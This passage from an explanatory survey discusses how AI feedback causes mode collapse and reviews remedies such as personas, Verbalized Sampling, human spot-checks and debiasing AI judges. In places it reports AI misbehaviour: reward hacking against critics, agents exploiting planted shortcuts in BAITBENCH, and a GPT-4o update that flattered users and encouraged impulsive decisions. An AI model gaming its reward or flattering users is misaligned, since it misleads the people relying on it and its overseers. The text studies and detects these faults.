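A developer can also have one model judge as several people, such as a retired teacher and a teenager, by describing a different persona in each prompt. This takes little work, but the personas may barely change the verdicts. In *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* (2026), model judges rated how relevant documents were to search queries. With most models, adding a persona changed the verdicts little, and agreement with people did not consistently improve. On the more interpretive queries, personas moved GPT-4o's verdicts further from people's. A prompt describing a demographic group can move verdicts towards that group's judgments or away from them, so *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) compares judges with the spread of labels from the group they are supposed to represent.

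Opinion surveys provide a more direct test of whether personas reproduce human disagreement. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) had GPT-4o answer 100 American survey questions as each of 100 personas. To match the real survey, 46% of the answers would have had to change, and modelling the personas on actual respondents did not reduce this error. In a smaller test with 50 calls per persona-question pair, 57% of the pairs produced the same answer every time. Asking GPT-4o in a single call, with no persona, what share of the public would choose each option cut the error to 22%.

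A developer could use a judge in the same way, by asking it what share of readers would prefer each of two poems and training the generator on its estimate. If the judge estimated the split correctly, the generator could keep as much variety as it would under the readers' own votes. The survey result makes this promising, but none of the trials described here trained a generator on such estimates.

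Matching the overall split is also not enough to show that a panel represents people. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give the example of two equally large groups, where 80% of one and 20% of the other favour a proposal. A model that swaps the two groups' opinions still reproduces the overall 50/50 split. A panel of personas could make the same mistake, so a developer would need to check each persona against real members of its group.

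### Mixing types of feedback

*Diverse AI Feedback For Large Language Model Alignment* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) varies the form of the feedback instead of the critic. GPT-3.5 gave three kinds of feedback on the answers of Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter model. It suggested improvements for Vicuna to carry out, rewrote the answer, or chose between two of Vicuna's answers. The researchers sorted 30,000 prompts by how predictable Vicuna's answer was according to its own probabilities. They used suggestions for the most predictable third, rewrites for the middle third and choices for the rest, then turned all the feedback into pairs of better and worse answers.

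Six language-processing researchers compared the models' responses to 300 prompts. With DPO, they preferred the model trained on mixed feedback in 51% of comparisons and the model trained only on choices in 19%, with ties in the rest. With reinforcement learning, the figures were 34% and 18%. Mixed feedback also delayed over-optimisation. As the training reward rose, the score from a separate reward model levelled off later than with any single type of feedback. That evidence is less independent than the human comparisons, because the same family of reward model had been used to help decide which feedback to use where.

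Using all three types of feedback on every prompt scored lower than using choices alone (0.67 against 0.80 with DPO), while the sorted mixture scored 1.01. The benefit therefore seems to come from matching the feedback to the prompt rather than from using more of it.

Yu and colleagues did not measure variety, so the trial does not show that mixed feedback preserves it. All the feedback came from GPT-3.5, so any consistent preference of that model could affect all three types of feedback. The method also assumes that a revised answer is always better than the original, which makes two-thirds of the labels one-sided by design. According to the theory, one-sided labels should encourage collapse.

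### Keeping the spread of opinion

An ordinary reward model gives each answer a single score, even when raters disagree. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when the disagreement comes from factors missing from the model's data, such as income or taste, the model ranks answers by Borda count. This is the average probability that an answer beats another one chosen at random, and it ignores how strongly each rater feels. In the paper's example, most users of a college-admissions assistant come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The assistant learns to mention the grant less, which helps the majority slightly and harms poorer students a great deal.

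Their alternative, distributional preference learning, estimates a range of possible scores for each answer. Suppose half of readers would give a free-verse poem 1 and the other half would give it 0, while everyone would give a plain quatrain 0.5. An ordinary reward model would score the two poems equally, but a distributional model could show that readers disagree only about the free-verse poem.

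The generator is still trained to maximise a single number, so the effect on variety depends on how the developer uses the spread. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a cautious rule that lowers the score of answers that divide opinion. They tested it on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The rule made the reward model much less likely to prefer answers produced by jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safety training. The same rule could make collapse worse for poems. Subtracting the standard deviation from the average gives the free verse 0 and the quatrain 0.5, and at a beta of 0.1 the optimal generator would favour the quatrain by 148 to 1.

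Serving both halves of the readership would require knowing which readers like which poems. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) points out that distributional preference learning estimates a separate spread of scores for each answer but doesn't record which rater held which views. The method therefore can't show whether the same readers dislike two different poems. It also needs labels that disagree, which a single judge can't supply if it always returns the same verdict.

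### Verbalized Sampling

Anyone can change a prompt, whereas changing the critics requires a new training run. Zhang and colleagues, who traced part of mode collapse to raters' preference for familiar text, propose a prompting method called Verbalized Sampling. To get a story about a bear, the user asks for five possible stories with a probability for each, and then draws one at random. Zhang and colleagues argue that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any request, so it answers a request for one joke with its most common joke, but a request for a distribution of jokes with a varied set. Listing the answers together also lets the model take earlier ones into account when it writes the next.

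For poems, stories and jokes, diversity measured with embeddings was 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as with ordinary requests. People also rated the similarity of pairs of outputs on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One answer per request | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

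For jokes, nearly all the improvement came from asking for a list rather than from asking for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also found that Verbalized Sampling had little advantage over a plain request for all the answers to a question. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the plain request covered 92.8% of the possible answers to simple questions, and the original Verbalized Sampling prompt covered 77.6%. With a small Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%. Asking for probabilities may still help with poems and stories, which have no complete list of right answers.

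An AI judge scored quality somewhat lower, though the drop was smaller for larger models. Larger models also gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones.

### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

The final draw in Verbalized Sampling matters because language models are bad at making it themselves. Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. In 200 separate calls, it answered A every time. When asked to describe the distribution, it gave the correct shares. Across five such tasks, the average error was 0.03 when the model described the distribution and at least 0.43 when it sampled, even with step-by-step reasoning. The model could describe each distribution by repeating its instructions, so the survey result is stronger evidence that models have learned more variety than they produce.

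Raising the temperature would not fix this, because on some tasks the model favoured one answer so strongly that restoring a 70/30 split would have needed a temperature of about 17, and the maximum was 2. It is therefore better to have an ordinary random-number generator choose from the model's list.

Post-training appears to cause much of the problem. In the OLMo 2 family, the sampling error rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after imitation training, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5 did not get worse after further training on code and other text without instructions, but its instruction-tuned version did. Jang and colleagues conclude that prompting does not fix the underlying problem and that a lasting solution probably involves changing the training objective. They suggest scoring groups of answers together, as several methods of diversity regularisation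 do.

### Missing answers and rare answers

A suitable prompt can bring back answers that collapse has only made rare by default, but not answers that training has removed. Schaeffer and colleagues challenged the Artificial Hivemind's conclusion about remedies with an experiment that bears on which of these has happened. They rewrote the request for a metaphor in five ways, including asking for a "creative" one, assigning the role of a poet known for startling imagery, and telling the model to avoid what most language models would write. They tried each version on 15 models and 12 topics.

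All five versions increased embedding diversity. The two strongest reduced the most common idea's share from 48% to about 34% of the answers an AI labeller could classify. The effective number of ideas rose only from about 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. The share of answers the labeller couldn't classify roughly doubled, from 20% to between 39% and 45%, so the count may have missed some new ideas, or some answers may have become harder to understand. Schaeffer and colleagues did not test quality. The experiment shows that prompts can make a model's most common idea less frequent, but not that they greatly widen its range of ideas.

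Zhang and colleagues offer stronger evidence that variety survives training. They had successive versions of Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model, continue poems. After DPO, the responses to ordinary requests retained 24% of the base model's diversity, while those produced with Verbalized Sampling retained 67%, so much of the variety missing from the default output was still accessible. A better prompt may recover the remaining third, or it may be lost.

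Training can also remove a kind of answer entirely. The models that Dierking and colleagues trained on one-sided labels eventually failed to give the other side's answer even when the prompt explicitly requested it. Those labels were artificially extreme, while Tulu 3 went through ordinary post-training, so in released assistants such answers are probably more often rare than removed. A developer can check which has happened by requesting the missing kind of answer directly.

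### The limits of prompting

Prompting mainly helps people who know to ask for variety, because a plain request still gets the default answer. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that companies could add such instructions themselves, through a system prompt or by rewriting requests before they reach the model. The model's weights would stay the same, and producing five answers to show one would take more computing time.

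Developers can also use these prompts when a model writes training data for other models. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each write 1,000 maths questions, then trained smaller models on worked solutions to them. The smaller models averaged 36.1% on three maths tests when the questions came from Verbalized Sampling, compared with 34.3% for a plain list and 30.6% for separate requests. Such prompts could reduce the loss of variety in imitation training, where Olmo 3 lost the most.

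Prompting does not correct the preferences the generator learned from the critic's feedback, so a request for five different stories may produce five stories about weddings. Asking for improbable answers may avoid this repetition, but it can also produce answers that are rare because they are bad, and the user then has to separate them from the good ones.

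## Human spot-checks

Diversity terms and prompts for variety don't change the critic's preferences, and critics on a panel can share the same mistakes. To learn where critics and people differ, a developer has to ask people. Their time is expensive, so in a spot-check they review only a small sample. Their verdicts can reveal an unwanted habit, correct the critic's average score or correct the training labels. No one appears to have published a trial of spot-checks as a remedy for mode collapse under AI feedback, so the case for them rests on statistics, experiments with related problems and accounts of deployed systems.

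### Finding a habit

If a habit appears in a share $f$ of a generator's outputs, a random sample of $n$ outputs contains at least one example with probability

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

However, a reviewer can rarely recognise a habit from one example. A single story that ends at a wedding gives them no reason to object, but three might make them suspicious. The table gives the chances for a habit that appears in 1% of outputs.

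| Outputs reviewed | At least one example | At least three examples |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39% | 1% |
| 300 | 95% | 58% |
| 630 | 99.8% | 95% |

As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance of one example takes $3/f$ outputs, and a 95% chance of three takes about $6.3/f$.

These figures assume the reviewer notices every example. If the reviewer misses half of them, the chance of noticing at least three in a sample of 300 falls from 58% to 19%. The goblins in ChatGPT's answers were easy to recognise because so few ordinary answers mention goblins. A tendency to end on a reassuring note is harder to notice, even if it affects far more outputs.

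### Single outputs and batches

Reviewers who read one output at a time may approve everything that a collapsed generator writes, as with the hundred poems about a sailor. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) therefore treats mode collapse as a failure of measurement. During training, the reward rises, the KL divergence settles and individual outputs score well, as they would in a healthy run. Only a measure taken over many outputs reveals the loss of diversity. Such a measure is usually available because a diversity score requires only the outputs, but most training runs don't include one.

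Bajaj argues from earlier literature and reports no new experiment on mode collapse. Pandey (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild*, describes a similar real case. A recommendation system began showing people highly repetitive content while its accuracy scores stayed within their normal range. Its operators confirmed the problem only one to two weeks later, when they measured variety directly. The system had learned from user engagement, not from an AI critic, so the case is stronger evidence about accuracy scores than about AI feedback.

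An older experiment shows that human reviewers can miss a lack of variety too. In *Judge the Judges*, Gârbacea, Carton and colleagues (2019) had 900 crowd workers label 3,600 product reviews as real or machine-written. Half of the reviews came from Amazon and half from 12 text generators. The generators with the least varied output fooled people the most, but classifiers trained on thousands of examples caught those generators easily. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that people compared each review with the real ones they were used to reading, and that its similarity to other generated reviews hardly affected their decision.

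The generators date from before 2018, and the workers judged whether a review was real, not whether it was good. Each worker saw 20 reviews together, ten of them machine-written, but with 12 generators in the pool, a worker would seldom have seen more than a few from any one of them. Reviewers therefore need to see a batch from a single generator.

To detect collapse within a prompt, reviewers need several answers to the same request. Ten answers make 45 pairs, so repetition shows up quickly. If a generator covers 20 subjects equally often, a batch of ten poems has a 93% chance of containing a repeated subject. With 100 subjects, the chance is still 37%. One repeat is weak evidence of collapse, but eight poems about sailors in a batch of ten would be hard to explain otherwise. A batch of human answers to the same request would show how much repetition to expect.

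Reviewing several answers to each prompt reduces the number of prompts a spot-check can cover. A developer with time to review 300 outputs might take one answer to each of 300 prompts or ten answers to each of 30. If a fault affects only 1% of prompts, the first plan has a 95% chance of including one of them and the second only 26%. The first plan can still reveal habits that recur across prompts, such as the weddings, if the same reviewer reads many of the outputs together. A sensible spot-check probably includes both single answers and batches.

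### Random and targeted samples

Random sampling is the only simple way to estimate how common a fault is, but it is often an inefficient way to find one. Suppose a habit appears in 1% of all outputs, and every case is among the 5% with the highest rewards, so a fifth of those outputs have it. A random sample of 50 from all outputs has a 39% chance of including at least one case, while a random sample of 50 from the top 5% is almost certain to include one. Over-optimisation makes this pattern likely because training favours whatever the critic overrates.

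Another way to target a sample is to pick cases on which two AI judges disagree, but this misses the mistakes they share. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a test of whether AI agents exploit shortcuts planted in machine-learning tasks, used two judges that agreed on 93.6% of runs. People then labelled 31 runs, most of them chosen for their difficulty. The judges agreed on 23 of the runs with clear labels, and people accepted their verdict on only 18 of those 23. The researchers do not treat this as an estimate of the judges' accuracy, because easy runs would have given a higher figure. The result does show that reviewing only the disagreements would have missed some errors.

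Reviewers can also compare versions of the generator saved at different points in training to find when a bad habit began, which helps a developer decide which version to return to. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this procedure with an AI agent and suggests it for people too. The agent surveyed outputs from the whole run, picked a suspicious feature, found one version without it and a later one with it, and then narrowed the gap. If each comparison halves the gap, 100 saved versions take about seven comparisons. The agent succeeded in three of four cases, mostly on habits visible in the wording or layout, and the researchers warn that subtler ones may need closer reading.

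### Correcting a critic's average score

A spot-check can also measure how far the critic's approval overstates people's. Suppose that people would approve a share $\theta$ of the outputs. The judge's sensitivity is the share of those outputs that it approves too. Its specificity is the share of the remaining outputs, the ones people would reject, that it also rejects. The judge's overall approval rate $p$ combines its correct approvals and its mistaken ones:

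$$p = \theta \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-\theta)(1-\text{specificity})$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the corrected score:

$$\theta = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

If a judge approves 90% of outputs, and its sensitivity and specificity are estimated from human checks at 0.98 and 0.30, the corrected approval rate is $0.20/0.28$, or about 71%. The judge approves nearly all the outputs that people approve, but also 70% of those they reject.

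Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to correct the results of imperfect screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI judges and adds a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in the human checks. In the paper's simulations, this interval contained the true score about 95% of the time, while an interval around the raw score almost never did.

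The correction can be imprecise because dividing by 0.28 multiplies every error in the numerator by more than three. If people had checked 100 good outputs and 100 bad ones to obtain the sensitivity and specificity above, the corrected score would be uncertain by about 12 percentage points either way. If they had instead judged 200 random outputs and ignored the AI judge, the uncertainty would have been only 6 points, so for this judge the correction is worse than using human judgments alone.

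Lee, Zeng and colleagues calculate when the corrected score beats human-only evaluation. If AI verdicts are unlimited and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 0.85. At 0.90, the corrected score is better if true approval is between 17% and 83%. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' answers, and none qualified, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On the easier AlpacaEval benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini qualified.

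The threshold is harder to reach on questions of taste. If readers split 55/45 between two poems, no judge can match more than 55% of their individual votes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues assume that people agree or have a rule for settling disagreements, and they leave divided opinion to future work. The formula is therefore more useful for faults such as factual errors than for the preferences that a uniform critic is likely to erase.

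The correction also assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The share of good outputs can change without biasing the correction, which is an advantage over some rival methods. But training against a judge tends to produce bad outputs that the judge fails to reject, so its specificity falls. If specificity was 0.70 when people checked the judge and has since dropped to 0.30, a developer who still used the old figure would correct a 90% approval rate to 88%, when the true share of good outputs was 71%. The human checks therefore have to use outputs from the current generator.

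### Correcting the training labels

A corrected average doesn't change what the generator learns, because training depends on the rewards of individual answers. Changing those rewards requires combining human and AI labels. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes human feedback as noisy but with little bias, and AI feedback as biased but with little noise. A few human labels might therefore remove the bias from a large number of AI labels.

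If human comparisons are pooled with a much larger number from an AI critic, the human ones have almost no effect. Suppose that the critic prefers the rhymed poem in 98% of 99,000 comparisons, while readers prefer it in 55% of 1,000. The pooled share is 97.6%, only 0.4 percentage points below the critic's own.

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, use the human labels to estimate the critic's bias instead. The critic labels the human-labelled pairs as well, and their method, debiased DPO, subtracts the difference from the usual training loss:

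$$L = L_{\text{AI}} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\big[\ell_i(\text{AI label}) - \ell_i(\text{human label})\big]$$

Here $L_{\text{AI}}$ is the average DPO loss on the large AI-labelled set, $n$ is the number of human-labelled pairs, and $\ell_i$ is the loss on the $i$-th pair. The weight $w_i$ is larger for kinds of pairs that are more common in the AI-labelled set than in the human-labelled one. In the poem example, the critic's figure is 43 points above the readers' on the shared pairs, and subtracting 43 points from 98% gives the readers' 55%.

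With 1,000 human votes, that 55% is still uncertain by about 3 points either way, and training magnifies the error. At a beta of 0.1, the optimal odds for the rhymed poem are 2 to 1 if its share is 52%, but 25 to 1 if its share is 58%. Even a perfect correction only gives the generator that human labels would have produced, which at a beta of 0.01 has still collapsed almost totally.

The method assumes that the human labels are right, that both sets of labels cover similar prompts, and that the human-labelled answers include every kind of answer in the AI-labelled set. Like ordinary RLHF, Debiased DPO also assumes that one scale of quality explains everybody's choices. A second method, DIPO, drops this last assumption. It builds on the bounded objective of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, and directly estimates how often people would prefer the generator's answers to the reference model's.

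Xia and colleagues tested the methods on three tasks, each with a deliberately biased critic. One critic favoured whichever answer came first, one favoured longer summaries, and one favoured text to which its own model assigned high probability. The critics' labels matched the trusted labels only 63–67% of the time. By default, 20% of the labels were trusted. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each trained model won. Models trained on film reviews were compared with the starting model, and those trained on the other two tasks were compared with the datasets' own answers.

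| Task | DPO on pooled labels | Debiased DPO | DPO on trusted labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Dialogue | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |

The correction closed about 30% to 55% of the gap. However, the trusted labels in these tests came from models, not from people comparing the answers. A sentiment model supplied them for the film reviews and Claude Haiku 5.5 for the other tasks, and the same models then judged the results. When a GPT model not used in training was the judge, the gains were smaller, at 2.2 points for the summaries and 1.6 for the dialogue.

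More trusted labels did not always help. For summaries, raising their share from 20% to 30% improved debiased DPO under both judges, but DIPO's result under the GPT judge fell from 67.0% to 63.5%, below the 68.8% for its uncorrected counterpart. DIPO+, which adds a term based only on the trusted labels, did better. At its default strength, that term has the same effect on the optimum as halving beta, so some of the improvement may come from a weaker KL penalty, which would probably also reduce diversity. Xia and colleagues did not measure diversity, so it is unknown whether any of these methods preserves it.

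### Keeping human data

Research on model collapse is more encouraging about small amounts of human material. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) compared two ways of training successive models on their predecessors' output. In a simple linear model, the error grows steadily with each generation if new data replace the old, but stays below a fairly small limit if new data accumulate alongside the original human data. As *Position* (2025) points out, the human share of an accumulating dataset still shrinks towards zero, so avoiding this kind of collapse doesn't require a fixed share of human data.

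Results for diversity are more mixed. In *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (2023), a model trained only on its predecessors' text had lost all variety by the 39th generation. Adding fresh human data in each generation slowed the decline but did not stop it. But *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) cites earlier work in which even a small reserve of real data stabilised training.

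The result transfers only in part to AI feedback, because feedback selects some outputs over others. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) show this in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, using data drawn from a bell curve. Without selection, replacing the data eventually reduces the spread to zero, while accumulating the data preserves most of the spread, about 98% on average if each generation adds 100 samples. But if each generation keeps only the samples closest to a preferred target, the spread shrinks to zero even when the data accumulate, and the average moves to the target.

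A critic that prefers one kind of answer selects in much the same way. Keeping the original human text protects against the accidental loss of rare material, but it can't offset a preference that the critic applies again in every generation. The proof assumes a single target, so it would not cover a critic that rates several kinds of answer equally highly. Adding human data in every generation might do more than keeping one original set, though *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) describes this as a partial remedy. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) finds that long-run behaviour depends on whether human reference data stay in the mixture, and raises the question of how to maintain a chosen level of diversity as efficiently as possible.

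Human verdicts also go out of date as the generator changes, because a comparison of two early outputs may be little help in judging later ones. Human text doesn't have this problem, since a poem by a person remains an example of human writing. Liu and colleagues note that many systems trained on AI feedback keep some human supervision to anchor quality. What this supervision covers matters as much as how much of it there is. In Constitutional AI, for example, people compared outputs for helpfulness, so their comparisons couldn't directly correct the AI's verdicts on harmlessness.

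### Raters and their cost

The number of raters each output needs depends on the purpose. To estimate average approval, a developer who can collect 300 ratings should usually get one rating on each of 300 outputs, because this averages over differences between outputs as well as between people. Finding out whether people are divided about a particular output takes more raters per output. Three raters can easily agree by chance, and even ten will be unanimous about 11% of the time if 80% of people prefer one of two answers. With 25 raters, the number behind each item in the Artificial Hivemind ratings, a share near one half is still uncertain by about 20 percentage points, so 25 raters can distinguish an 80/20 split from an even one, but not a 55/45 split.

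Extra raters also help less when they make the same mistakes. In the product-review experiment, individual workers were right 66.6% of the time, and the majority vote of five workers was right 72.6% of the time. The majority would have been right about 79% of the time if their errors had been independent, but some of the fake reviews evidently fooled most people.

People tend to favour familiar text, so reviewers asked whether an output is good may reward the typical answers that the generator already overproduces. Asking them instead how many different ideas a batch contains avoids some of this bias, because they don't have to say which idea is best.

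AI assistance can make a review faster but less independent. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, gave 71 people AI tools for finding faults in shopping assistants. The auditors often accepted the tools' assessments and draft reports with few changes. In a spot-check, accepting the AI critic's assessments this way would hide the disagreements between reviewer and critic that the check is meant to find. Reviewers should therefore record their own verdict before they see the critic's.

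If one output takes two minutes to review, a sample of 300 takes ten hours and a sample of 630 takes 21. Measuring specificity can take much longer, because reviewers have to find enough bad outputs. If 29% of outputs are bad, they need to review about 350 random outputs to find 100 bad ones. If only 5% are bad, they need to review about 2,000, which takes 67 hours. The developer may have to repeat this work because the critic's accuracy can change during training.

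### Acting on reviewers' objections

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a spot-check that the company overruled. Before OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, experienced staff talked to the model, and some reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because automated evaluations looked good and the small group of users who had tried it seemed to like it. The updated model was markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release.

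The fault can't be blamed on AI critics alone, because the update also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company called the release the wrong decision and promised to give spot-checks more weight, including by blocking launches on qualitative signals even when the measurements look good.

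The testers' warning was hard to act on, partly because it was vague. Some testers had been more concerned about the change in tone and style, and the hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Setting a threshold in advance would make such a warning easier to use. For example, a launch could be stopped if reviewers found at least three examples of the same fault in 300 outputs. This rule would catch a fault with a true rate of 1% about 58% of the time. If the true rate were a tolerable 0.1%, the rule would stop the launch only about 0.4% of the time.
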